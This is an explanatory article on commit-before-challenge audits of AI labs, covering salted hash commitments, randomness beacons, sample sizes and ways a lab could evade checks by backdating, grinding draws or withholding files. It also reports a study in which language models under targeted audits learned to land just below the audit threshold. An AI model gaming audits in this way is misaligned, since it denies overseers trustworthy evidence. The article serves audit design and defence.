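# Commit-before-challenge audits of AI development

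## Why must a developer commit before it learns what will be checked?

A commit-before-challenge audit is a way of checking a large set of records by inspecting a few of them. The record holder first publishes a short code that fixes the records' contents, and learns only afterwards which records an auditor wants to see. Colorado checks its vote counts in roughly this way, and researchers have proposed similar schemes for arms-control declarations, automated decisions by government agencies and tests of AI. In AI, the record holder is usually a company that develops models (a lab, for short), and the records might be test results, lists of training data or logs of the computation that produced a model. Outsiders want to know whether the lab's statements about these things are true. The lab has reasons, some of them good, for not handing everything over: trade secrets, users' privacy, and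 test questions that lose their value once models can train on them.

Suppose a lab has run 10,000 safety tests on a new model. Each test produced a transcript and a grade, and the lab says all the grades are correct. It offers to show 100 transcripts as evidence.

If the lab picks the 100, the offer is almost worthless, because a lab with 9,900 wrong grades could still fill the sample with the 100 right ones. So the auditor should pick, preferably at random. But if the auditor asks for number 4,417 and the lab has until Friday to send it, somebody at the lab can open the file, see that the grade is wrong, and either correct it or rewrite the transcript to fit. The auditor has no way to tell. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about the logs that computer programs keep, which are ordinary files that people can rewrite until they bear no relation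 to what the program did. A random choice helps the auditor only if the lab can no longer alter what was chosen. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol designed around this requirement, in which the holder has to commit to the data before anyone knows the selection.

### Fixing a record without showing it

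In cryptographic terms, the lab is the prover, the party whose claim is at issue, and the auditor is the verifier, the party that checks it. The lab starts by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document in a safe place. A commitment is binding if the lab cannot later swap in different data that fit it, and hiding if the published value reveals nothing about the data. Later, in a step called the opening, the lab reveals the data so that others can check them against the commitment.

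The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a US government standard, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always has the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose a lab's record is a single letter, c if the model complied with the safety rules in a test and v if it violated them. The SHA-256 hash of the letter c begins 2e7d2c03 and ends a25aefc6. Publishing this value would bind the lab but hide nothing, since anyone can hash both letters and see which one matches. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) state in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that working back from a hash is infeasible when the messages come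 from a random distribution with high entropy, meaning that there are far too many candidates to try. Grades, dates and the names of well-known datasets do not meet this condition. Even a long document fails if an outsider already has a copy and only wants to know whether it is in the lab's collection.

The remedy is a salt, a random string that the lab puts in front of the data before hashing. With the toy salt ab, the lab hashes abc and publishes a value that begins ba7816bf and ends f20015ad. To open the commitment it reveals the salt and the letter, and the verifier hashes abc and compares. Two letters are of course much too short, because an outsider could run through every pair in no time. NoCherry uses 32 bytes of salt for each item, which leaves 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The length also has to be the same every time, or the lab could later say that the salt was a and the record was bc.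 In full, the commitment to item *i* in NoCherry is

*cᵢ* = SHA-256(tag ‖ *sᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ*)

where *hᵢ* is the hash of the file itself, *sᵢ* is the salt, the tag is a fixed label and ‖ joins strings end to end.

Hash functions can become insecure over time. Philippe and colleagues cite SHA-1, an older function for which researchers produced two different PDFs with the same hash, many years after cryptographers had begun to expect it. They suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment stays binding as long as one of them is sound.

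Ten thousand separate commitments are awkward to publish, so the lab can use a Merkle tree to combine them into one. The commitments are the leaves of the tree. The lab hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains, the root. Publishing the root commits the lab to every transcript at once. To open one commitment, the lab supplies the transcript, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the path to check whether it ends at the published root. For 10,000 transcripts, this takes at most 14 neighbouring hashes, or 448 bytes, and the contents of the other 9,999 stay private.

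### The order of the steps

With these parts an audit runs as follows.

1. The lab fixes its records by computing the commitments and the root.
2. It registers the root somewhere that gives it a date others can trust.
3. Someone draws the challenge, which is the choice of items that the lab must open. (In other audits the lab must rerun the items, or prove something about them.) The lab must not be able to predict the challenge when it commits.
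4. The lab opens the chosen items.
5. The auditor checks them.

Committing takes the lab little computing time. Karamuk and colleagues report that committing to 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds on a laptop, though nobody has yet used the current version of their software in production. The hard part is making sure the lab commits before it learns what will be checked.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen when the challenge comes before the commitment. They studied schemes in which a model's owner proves, without revealing the model, that it reaches some standard of accuracy or fairness on an auditor's test data. If the owner sees the test data before committing to a model, the proof can be valid but worthless as evidence of how the model performs on other data. In one experiment, a model passed with over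 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored less than 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partially vulnerable. The cryptography in those papers was sound, but the owner could know the test data when it committed. They propose testing on data independent of the model and its training data, which in practice means fresh data that the owner has not seen when it commits.

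Registration guards against backdating. Without a trustworthy date, a lab can wait for the draw, alter the chosen items and then produce a commitment it says it made last month. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In NoCherry, the holder sends its commitment to several independent servers, each of which signs a timestamped receipt, so backdating works only if all the servers the auditor relies on collude. A publication date shows that a commitment existed by a certain day, but sometimes the auditor also needs to know that it is recent, for instance when the records are a current inventory. Philippe and colleagues therefore have an outside party supply a random number that goes into the hashed message, so the prover could not have computed the hash before receiving the number.

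The random draw that decides what will be checked is compromised if the lab can predict it, or can repeat it until it likes the result (cryptographers call this grinding). If an auditor draws in private, the public has to trust the auditor. Audit designers therefore tend to favor dice and randomness beacons, which are public services that emit random values on a schedule.

A lab may also fail to open an item. The mathematics does not prevent it from committing to gibberish or deleting a file later. Kroll and colleagues point out that everyone can then see that something is wrong, but not what. They compare this to a rule of US civil procedure under which a court may presume that electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately let it disappear. NoCherry is stricter and counts any selected item without an opening as a failure, regardless of intent. Otherwise, a lab could delete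 any file it did not want to show and claim to have lost it.

Checking a transcript takes two steps. The easier one is to recompute the hashes, which shows that transcript 4,417 is the one the lab committed to. Somebody must then read the transcript and grade it again to check that the grade is right. Neither step detects what the lab left out. If the lab ran 12,000 tests and committed only to the best 10,000, every opened transcript could still pass both checks. The population, meaning the full set of items that the claim is about, is all 12,000 tests, but Karamuk and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the committed set. Something outside the protocol has to show that the committed set is the whole population.

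### Elections, treaties and government decisions

Election officials have the most practice with this kind of audit. In a risk-limiting audit, auditors compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result and keep adding ballots until the evidence for the result is strong enough or they have done a full hand count (Lindeman and Stark, 2012, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*). The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops short of the full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

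The calendar in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) follows the five steps closely. By the tenth day after the election, most counties must send the state a list of their ballots and where they are stored, a file showing how the machines read each ballot, and the hashes of both. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at least 20 times, and a public formula uses the digits to select ballots. Audit boards with members from different parties then retrieve those paper ballots and compare them with the machines' readings. Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, using 20 ten-sided dice. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that 16 states already use the method.

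She also quotes a critic, the podcaster Joe Oltmann, who said that a dice roll is not an audit and demanded a hand count of the whole race, along with every record of who had custody of the ballots. But a sample can be enough to confirm a winner. In Merced County, California, in 2011, auditors confirmed the winners of two city contests at a 10% risk limit by looking at 198 of 7,120 ballots. The demand for custody records is fair, and Lindeman and Stark would agree with it. They write that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, the audit might be "mere theater".

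In Merced, the auditors posted their reading of the ballots on a website before the draw, so anyone could verify that it did not change during the audit. This bound them to their reading without hiding it. A lab willing to publish all its transcripts could do the same and would need no salts. Elections still have an advantage over a lab, because paper ballots are a separate physical record that voters had a chance to look at, whereas a lab's transcripts are files written by its own computers.

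Arms control is closer to the lab's situation because secrecy matters there. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would serve as a target list. Philippe and colleagues proposed dividing the map of the country into 151,200 grid points and giving each point a leaf in a Merkle tree. Some 100 to 200 leaves would hold the details of a site, and the rest would hold a commitment to nothing. North Korean diplomats could then bring the root to the talks on a piece of paper and open one site at a time as the talks advanced. The empty leaves help with omissions. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether that leaf was empty. An empty leaf would lead to a special inspection.

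The order in which sites are checked is less settled. According to the paper, random selection would give the United States more confidence, but North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known. A prover who chooses the order has made a commitment but doesn't face a challenge chosen by someone else. Later work by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, specifies random selection. In its example, a state shows satellites empty missile silos selected by public random number generators (UNIDIR 2025).

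Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the treaty proposal, had earlier worked with Kroll on *Accountable Algorithms*, which applied commitments to decisions that government computers make about people. Kroll and colleagues wanted an agency to commit to its decision rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. A court could later compel the agency to open the commitment and check whether it had applied that rule. One of their cases is the lottery for US diversity visas, where the random choices need the same protection as the rule. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so committing to a rule in advance cannot guarantee a fair result. That seems right, and it also applies to AI, because a commitment does not stop a lab from choosing a bad test.

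### Cheats who fear exposure, and honest mistakes

Committing before being challenged comes from cryptography, where in many proofs the prover commits, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover responds. A dishonest prover can prepare for some challenges but not all. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) uses a variant called cut-and-choose. One party sends several encrypted versions of the same program, the other asks it to open all but one, and they use the unopened one if the rest are sound. A sender who includes one bad version escapes detection only if that version is the one left unopened. This step therefore exposes the cheat two times in three with three versions, and nine times in ten with ten.

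Those odds would not satisfy a cryptographer who wants cheating to be practically impossible. Aumann and Lindell argue that they are often good enough, because many real parties are "covert adversaries", willing to cheat only if they expect not to be caught. They have in mind companies and institutions that the embarrassment would seriously harm. They define the deterrence factor ε as the minimum probability that an attempt to cheat is detected, and say explicitly that a party may weigh this risk against the gain. A lab with customers, investors and regulators plausibly fits the description, at least until a single release is worth more to it than its reputation. A lab's auditor has worse odds of catching cheating, though, because cut-and-choose opens nearly everything, while a sample of 100 transcripts from 10,000 has a one in a hundred chance of including any particular one.

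The same audit also finds unintentional errors. Lindeman and Stark define the risk limit without regard to why the outcome is wrong, and the causes they list range from voters' mistakes and faulty configuration to deliberate fraud. They expect a few small discrepancies in any count because voters mark ballots in odd ways, and their method calls for drawing more ballots before rejecting the result. A lab's graders will also make occasional mistakes. A single mistake would disprove a claim that all 10,000 grades are correct, so a careful lab would do better to claim an error rate it can accept. The commitment also helps the auditor tell when a problem arose. If the transcript matches its hash and the grade is wrong, the grade was already wrong when the lab committed, through carelessness or by design. If the hash does not match, the file has changed since, and the lab needs to explain why.

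## How is the sample drawn, and how much cheating does it catch?

Karamuk and colleagues describe NoCherry in enough detail that an outsider can recompute a whole draw. Suppose the lab with the 10,000 graded safety tests uses NoCherry and has agreed with its auditor to open 1% of the transcripts.

The lab salts and hashes each transcript together with its grade. NoCherry does not yet combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, so the lab lists all 10,000, at about 67 bytes each. It adds the share of items it will have to open, a name for the audit, and the number *a* of the current round of drand, a randomness beacon that emits a new value every three seconds. Then it signs the whole package. The value from round *a* + 2, which does not exist yet, will determine the sample.

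The lab sends the package to several servers at once, each run by a different operator. Each server records the arrival time on its own clock and accepts the package only if round *a* + 2 is still more than a second away. This gives the lab between two and five seconds from the start of signing to reach them all. A server that receives the package too late must refuse it and may not use a later round instead.

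The signed package fixes the beacon round so that every server uses the same value. In an earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, each server waited for the next beacon value after the package arrived, so two servers that received the same package a moment apart could end up using different values. Karamuk and colleagues reproduced the problem by delaying packages on purpose. When the last of three servers received the package 1.5 seconds after the first, the servers disagreed about the round in half of the trials. Different rounds nearly always produced different samples, so a lab could have shown whichever it preferred. With the round fixed in the signed package, no two accepting servers disagreed in 630 trials.

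Once round *a* + 2 appears, anyone can work out the sample. In what NoCherry calls batch mode, the beacon value and the hash of the package together seed a shuffle of the list, and the lab has to open exactly 100 items. In per-item mode, the software computes a number for each item *i*,

*vᵢ* = first 64 bits of HMAC(*ρ*; tag ‖ *h* ‖ *cᵢ*)

where *ρ* is the beacon value, *h* is the hash of the package, *cᵢ* is the item's salted hash, and HMAC is a standard way of hashing data with a key so that the output looks random. The item is in the sample if *vᵢ* is below *p* × 2⁶⁴, which gives every item the same chance *p*, independently of the others.

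Each server signs a receipt that records the package, the time, the beacon value and the list of selected items, and the lab opens those items. Anyone who has the receipts and the opened files can then check the signatures, the times, the draw and the hashes on their own computer, even if the servers have since shut down. For 100,000 items, checking a receipt takes less than a quarter of a second. The lab may also show transcripts it chose itself, but NoCherry marks these separately so nobody can mistake them for part of the random sample.

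Karamuk and colleagues admit that their assumption of at least one honest server is "close to the property one would like to prove".

### Dice, auditors and beacons

If the lab supplies the random number, nobody else can check that it was drawn at random. An auditor who supplies it must be able to show the public that the selection was not biased for or against the lab. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project of the US standards institute NIST, aims to prevent auditors from biasing selections "(or being accused of it)". An honest auditor therefore also benefits from giving up the choice of number, because doing so makes the auditor harder to accuse of bias.

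Dice need no software and are easy to understand. Pennsylvania uses them for its election audits, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023). Officials there rolled 20 ten-sided dice, which have 10²⁰ possible results. But somebody has to organize an event, and people who were not in the room have to believe those who were. This works for an election, which happens on a known date, but would be tiresome for a lab that commits to new records every week.

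A beacon runs all the time. NIST's emits a signed 512-bit value about once a minute, and hashes link the values into a chain, so NIST could not quietly rewrite an old one. But users still have to trust NIST, as the single operator, not to know the values early. drand spreads that trust across a coalition of operators called the League of Entropy, which has 15 member organizations according to drand's website. When drand (2023) announced the three-second service, 12 of its 22 nodes would have had to collude to predict a value. Even then they could not have changed it, because the group's key and the round number determine each value. Predicting it would still undermine an audit, because a lab that knows the value in advance also knows the sample.

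drand's *Security Model* lists some milder failures. Attackers who knock out enough nodes can halt the beacon, and an attacker who controls some nodes and disables others may see a value before everyone else and hold it back. Neither should help a lab much in NoCherry, where the servers go by the scheduled time of a round and not by when its value becomes public. The audit would just have to wait. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026), a comparison of beacon designs, argues that people notice a halted beacon more easily than one that an attacker has corrupted into giving false values. By that standard, an outage at drand is much less worrying than a secret collusion of 12 nodes, during which the values would look entirely normal.

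### What 100 transcripts can find

Suppose *k* of *n* items are bad and the auditor opens *m* of them. The sample misses every bad item only if all *m* come from the *n* − *k* good ones. Writing C(*n*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*, the chance of drawing at least one bad item is

*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

This is the formula for batch mode. In per-item mode each bad item escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so

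*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For the lab's 10,000 transcripts and a sample of exactly 100, the first formula gives these results:

| Wrong grades among 10,000 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.6% |
| 300 | 95.3% |
| 800 | 99.98% |

The audit is therefore very good at exposing a lab that graded carelessly throughout, but nearly useless against one that is hiding a single transcript. With only one bad item, the formula reduces to *m*/*n*, so the auditor would have to open 9,500 of the 10,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding it.

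One can also start from the share of bad items, *q*, and ask how many items the auditor needs. In a large set, each draw comes up good with probability 1 − *q*, so *m* draws all come up good with probability (1 − *q*)ᵐ. For a 95% chance of detection this must be at most 0.05, which means

*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

If 8% of the items are bad, a random sample of 36 has at least a 95% chance of including one of them. For the same chance, the auditor needs 299 items if 1% are bad and 2,995 if 0.1% are bad. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the required sample size is about 3/*q* when the fraction of bad items, *q*, is small, so it grows about tenfold when bad items are ten times rarer.

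The size of the whole set has little effect on the sample size needed. For a set of exactly 10,000 items, the three sample sizes fall to 36, 294 and 2,588. Financial auditors rely on the same fact. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for sampling in company audits, says that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. In its example, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true error rate being above 5% is acceptably low. This is consistent with the formula, because at a 5% error rate, 60 clean items in a row would turn up less than one time in twenty.

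A sample of 299 clean transcripts can support a claim that fewer than 1% of the grades are wrong, but not a claim that the model never explained how to make a nerve agent.

The two modes are about equally likely to catch a bad item when bad items are rare, but they can differ when bad items are common. Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 100 items, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1%. Batch mode opens exactly one item, so it has a 50% chance of catching a bad one. Per-item mode has only a 39.5% chance because it selects nothing in more than a third of draws, so a lab with few items should use batch mode.

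How many items an auditor can sample depends on how long each takes to check and how much private information it reveals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question lab staff, for perhaps 90 minutes at a time, to check whether they understand work that AI largely did for them. If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen meetings give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 meetings, and Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to rely on warning signs instead. Transcripts take less effort to check, but opening them reveals private information. A lab that lets auditors open a new random 10% of the same private test set ten times will have shown about 65% of it.

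The formulas also assume that reviewers recognize every bad item they open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which they might not. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching one particular deficient control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 0.32, and it rises to 0.686 over three annual audits. If the lab had 100 wrong grades and reviewers missed one in five of those they opened, the chance of detection would fall from about 64% to about 55%. Repeating the audit annually may help the lab's reviewers less, because the lab may have replaced the model before the second audit.

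### Faults that cluster

Auditors are more likely to catch a fault with the same size of sample if they have an idea where the faults are. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 transcripts are about biological weapons, and all 50 wrong grades are among them. A simple random sample of 100 has a 40% chance of including at least one wrong grade. If the auditor instead draws 50 from the biological weapons transcripts and 50 from the rest, the chance is over 99%. This is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata.

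Splitting the sample can also make cheating harder to catch. If the 50 wrong grades are all among the other 9,500 transcripts, the split sample finds at least one only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for the simple draw. The lab has to commit to the categories along with the transcripts, or it could move a transcript it didn't want checked into the lightly sampled group after the draw.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) saw both outcomes in real training runs in *ReplayAudit*. Their auditor reruns some training steps from sealed records to check a company that fine-tunes a language model for a client. It ranks the steps by how unusual their reported numbers look and takes about 80% of its sample from the top 15%. The researchers tampered with five steps in each 200-step run. When they set the learning rate four times too high, so that each update changed the model too much, three of the five steps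 ranked in the top 15% every time. The auditor then needed 19 samples for a 90% chance of picking a tampered step, compared with 74 under uniform random sampling. When they skipped updates instead, the ranking mostly missed the tampered steps, and the auditor needed 92 samples in two of three runs.

Xia and colleagues also timed complete audits on a smaller model. Stratified sampling cut the time by 49% or 67% for the high learning rates, depending on how many steps were bad, but took 38% longer for skipped updates. In all these comparisons, they knew where the tampering was when they set the sample sizes, which a real auditor would not. The company being audited also supplies the numbers used for the ranking. Sealing the numbers keeps the company from editing them later, but the company could have smoothed them before sealing them.

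There is some evidence that targets learn to avoid targeted audits. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which language models were audited during training. Some audits were random, and others selected answers on which two automatic quality measures disagreed by more than a threshold. Under targeted audits, an extra 3.7% of answers fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random ones. The first figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0.1% to 7.5%), but the difference is in the expected direction. Per audit, targeted audits did no better than random ones.

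It seems wise, then, to keep a good part of any sample fully random. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the Irish audit supervisor, allows auditors to project results only to the stratum they came from, so a clean sample of biological transcripts doesn't show whether the grades for cyberattacks are correct. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable and leave those items out of the sample. For example, if a single bad answer about nerve agents would be a disaster and the lab has 60 transcripts on the subject, the auditor should read all 60.

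### Files that go missing

The arithmetic above holds only if the auditor counts every selected item that the lab cannot open as a failure, as NoCherry requires.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor samples 100. There is a 35% chance that the sample contains no bad items and the lab escapes detection. If the auditor forgives one missing file, the lab also escapes when the sample contains exactly one bad item, which has a 39% chance of happening. This raises the lab's total chance of escape to 74%.

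Financial auditing has long had rules for selected items that can't be tested. Under the Irish standard, an auditor who cannot test an item by the planned method or a suitable alternative must treat it as an error. The standard gives lost documentation as an example. The auditor may choose a replacement only if the test does not apply to the item, as with a properly voided check. The US standard is slightly less strict. Auditors should first check whether counting the item as wrong would change their conclusion, and look for other evidence if it would. They should also consider what their inability to test the item implies about management's integrity.

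Designers of AI audits have mostly come to the same view. Xia and colleagues reject a training run if the company fails to open a selected record. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits put a project on hold if a meeting doesn't take place in time, and the project faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting happens. NoCherry's strict rule is recent, and the earlier draft said only that missing items "weaken trust".

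The rule will sometimes penalize an honest lab, for instance one that had to delete a transcript at a user's request. The fair way to handle such cases is to decide in advance to allow a few failures, and to draw a larger sample to compensate. If the auditor will tolerate one failed item of any kind and still wants a 95% chance of rejecting a set with 1% bad items, it must sample 473 items instead of 299.

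### Drawing again until the sample looks good

Everything so far assumes that the lab draws only once. A lab could instead commit to the same records several times and show the auditor only the best sample, which is called grinding. If a single draw catches the lab with probability *P*, then *g* hidden attempts all catch it with probability *P*ᵍ, so the lab finds a clean sample with probability 1 − *P*ᵍ. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample, five attempts raise the chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.88. With fifty bad items, the chance rises only from 0.0045 to 0.022. Grinding is therefore mainly a problem when there is so little cheating that a single sample already had a reasonable chance of being clean.

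Repeated draws are harmless if all of them count. An earlier guide, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol*, recommends committing to a single file, such as a model or a report, repeatedly. At a 10% chance per draw, the file comes up at least once in ten draws about 65% of the time. Repeated draws become a problem when the lab decides which ones the auditor hears about.

NoCherry fixes this by allowing only one draw per name. Before the audit starts, the auditor and the lab agree on a name (the lab's signing key, a label and a sequence number) and on the servers whose receipts the auditor will require. Each server is supposed to register only one commitment per name. The auditor requires receipts from all the servers for the same commitment, so one honest server is enough to stop the lab from getting a full set of receipts for two commitments under the same name.

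The lab could still try to escape a sample it dislikes. It can compute the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, before the auditor has seen any receipt. It could then abandon the commitment, claim that a server did not respond, and ask to start over under a new name. The auditor therefore checks with the servers directly. If any of them holds a commitment under the agreed name with the lab's signature, the audit uses that commitment, and the lab fails unless it can produce all the receipts and openings for it. The lab may use a new name only if every required server responds and none lists the old one.

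The drawback is that an honest lab can fail because someone else's server is slow. In the paper's tests, 14 of the 140 trials in which the lab's software relied partly on its own clock did not complete, and in each of those exactly one of the three servers refused the package for arriving too late. Under the name rule, all 14 would have been failed audits. All 14 involved an artificial delay of 2.5 to 3 seconds between the servers, so the rate means little by itself. Karamuk and colleagues mention that using a later round would give packages more time to arrive. This looks like an easy choice for a lab audit, which rarely needs its sample within six seconds.

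It is less clear how well the whole protocol would work in practice. A second, independent implementation of the hashing and selection agreed with the first on every test, which is some evidence that the code is correct. But the timing experiments used three servers on a local setup and an older version of the format, and tested little beyond the choice of round. They did not measure internet delays or clock drift. The security arguments have been sketched but not proved. The first planned deployment is a video benchmark for which several institutions will commit to private test cases, and there are no measurements from it yet.

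The name rule also doesn't stop a lab from registering under a second identity, because signing keys are free. To address this, institutions will join the video benchmark by invitation, and each will get a single node. That should be easy enough to do with a handful of large AI labs, but it doesn't ensure that the one commitment a lab registers covers everything it ran.

### Does cheating still pay?

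A sample that would probably miss a forged transcript may still be enough to discourage the forgery. Let *G* be what the lab gains if it gets away with cheating, *R* what it loses if caught, and *P* the chance of being caught. On average, cheating pays if (1 − *P*)*G* is more than *PR*. Honesty is therefore at least as good when

*P* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *R*)

or, put the other way round, when the loss is at least (1 − *P*)/*P* times the gain. The deterrence factor that Aumann and Lindell defined for covert adversaries plays the part of *P* here.

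Suppose a lab would gain $20 million from launching on schedule and needs to forge only one of 1,000 transcripts to do so. A 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of catching the forgery, so the lab will be deterred only if it expects to lose at least $180 million if caught. With a 5% sample, that figure rises to $380 million. If the lab has to forge ten transcripts, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of catching at least one, and the loss if caught need only be about $11 million.

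Grinding makes forgery much harder to deter. With five hidden attempts, the loss needed to deter ten forgeries rises from $11 million to about $148 million. For the single forgery, the chance of being caught falls to one in 100,000 and the loss needed is about $2 trillion, which is too large to be a credible threat. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to enforce one draw per name than to double the sample.

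The calculation assumes that a lab cares only about average outcomes and believes the penalty will be imposed, and both assumptions are open to doubt. It treats a 2% chance of losing 50 as equal to a 20% chance of losing 5. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared such pairs and found that, at the same expected fine, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. This result is only suggestive for companies, because a model in training learns from the penalties it receives and may almost never encounter a rare one, while a company can learn from other companies' fines.

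## What can be fixed in advance in an evaluation?

A random draw can establish that the lab's 10,000 transcripts are genuine, but the test itself may still have been rigged. The lab may have trained its model on the questions, the evaluator may have dropped questions after seeing the answers, and either may have chosen the pass mark after seeing the score. Commitments can prevent much of this if each party makes the right one at the right time.

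| Who commits | To what | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | The model, with its safeguards and settings | Tailoring the model to the questions |
| The evaluator | The test items and their correct answers | Replacing or dropping questions after seeing how the model did |
| Both | The protocol: metric, prompts, tools, number of attempts, pass mark | Changing the rules until the result suits |

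A lab can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) mentions a frontier lab that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer. Committing to each variant does not prevent this. But if the lab must register every variant before testing it, and every registration is counted, readers can see that the published score is the best of 27.

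### The model comes first

Luck and colleagues used decision trees, which sort cases by a chain of yes-or-no tests, as the models that passed on known audit data and failed on fresh data. They used six standard datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime, and most of their audit sets had 1,000 records. Each model chose between two answers, so the worst score on fresh data, under 30%, is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers could also fake fairness, with some models giving men and women favorable predictions at almost the same rate on the audit data but at almost completely different rates on other data. Their results for neural networks are only preliminary, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for a language model.

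Two plausible defenses did not work. Requiring the lab to prove that it trained the model correctly on committed data fails because the lab can prepare that data with the audit in mind. Comparing the training data with the audit data statistically also fell short, because the standard tests that Luck and colleagues tried regularly failed to detect a problem.

Drawing the test data only after the lab has committed to its model does work. This order is called commit-sample-prove, and some of the six vulnerable schemes need little other change. One of them, by Zhang and colleagues, proves the accuracy of a hidden decision tree, and its designers mention public datasets as possible test data. If the auditor draws the data after the commitment, the same proof also supports a conclusion about untested data.

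*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) warns that regulators who rely on a public dataset are also easy to fool with a different trick, in which a platform changes its answers for the regulator but not for its other users.

An audit like this needs new questions for each new model. Once the lab has seen the questions, its next model is no longer independent of them, even if nobody means to cheat, because test questions end up in training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data that the model's owner has largely seen.

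The new order does not help when the lab has to supply the data. One of the nine schemes certifies that the training method protected the privacy of the people in the training data, and the auditor has no test set to draw for that scheme. Luck and colleagues suggest that those people could each sign their own record, but leave the design to future work.

### How many fresh questions?

Let *p* be the share of all possible questions that the model would get wrong, and *p̂* the share it gets wrong among *n* fresh ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the two differ by δ or more is

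Pr(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*δ²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8

so the auditor needs 738 questions. A margin of one point takes 18,445, because the number grows with the square of the precision.

Luck and colleagues build the margin into the pass mark so that an honest lab rarely fails by chance. Suppose the lab claims that its model errs at most 10% of the time. With 738 questions, the auditor passes the model if it gets at most 110 (15%) wrong. The chance of failing a model that meets the claim is then at most one in twenty, as is the chance of passing a model that errs more than 20% of the time. The audit therefore supports only a 20% limit on the error rate, which is a loose guarantee for anything dangerous. Luck and colleagues suggest 40,000 questions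 for a margin of one percentage point with an error probability below 0.1%. That may be practical when a computer does the grading, but hardly when experts do.

The calculation also assumes that the lab submits one model. If it commits to 27 versions, tests them all on the same questions and reports the best, the auditor needs a modest increase, to 1,397 questions, to keep every score within 5 points at the same confidence. This number is enough only if the lab fixed all 27 versions before the test. If it adjusts each version after seeing how the previous one scored, the later versions depend on the questions and the formula no longer applies.

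### Questions the lab must not see

Questions can be both fixed in advance and fresh, because they only have to be new to the lab. An evaluator can write 5,000 questions in spring, publish the root of a Merkle tree over them and keep the questions secret. In summer the lab commits to its model, and a randomness beacon then selects 738 questions from the pool. The lab could not prepare for them, and the evaluator could not change them to help or hurt this particular model. The pool is large enough for six such audits. Nobody could tell from the commitments whether the evaluator had secretly shown the pool to the lab, so the evaluator's independence still matters.

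Evaluators have other reasons for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that some test questions, such as those about cyberattacks, can be dangerous if they leak. Evaluators may also want to hide their metrics, since a developer who knows the metric can build a model to satisfy it. Evaluators usually test a proprietary model by sending it questions over a connection that the developer runs, which lets the developer record the questions. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 took only the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not the fully secret one.

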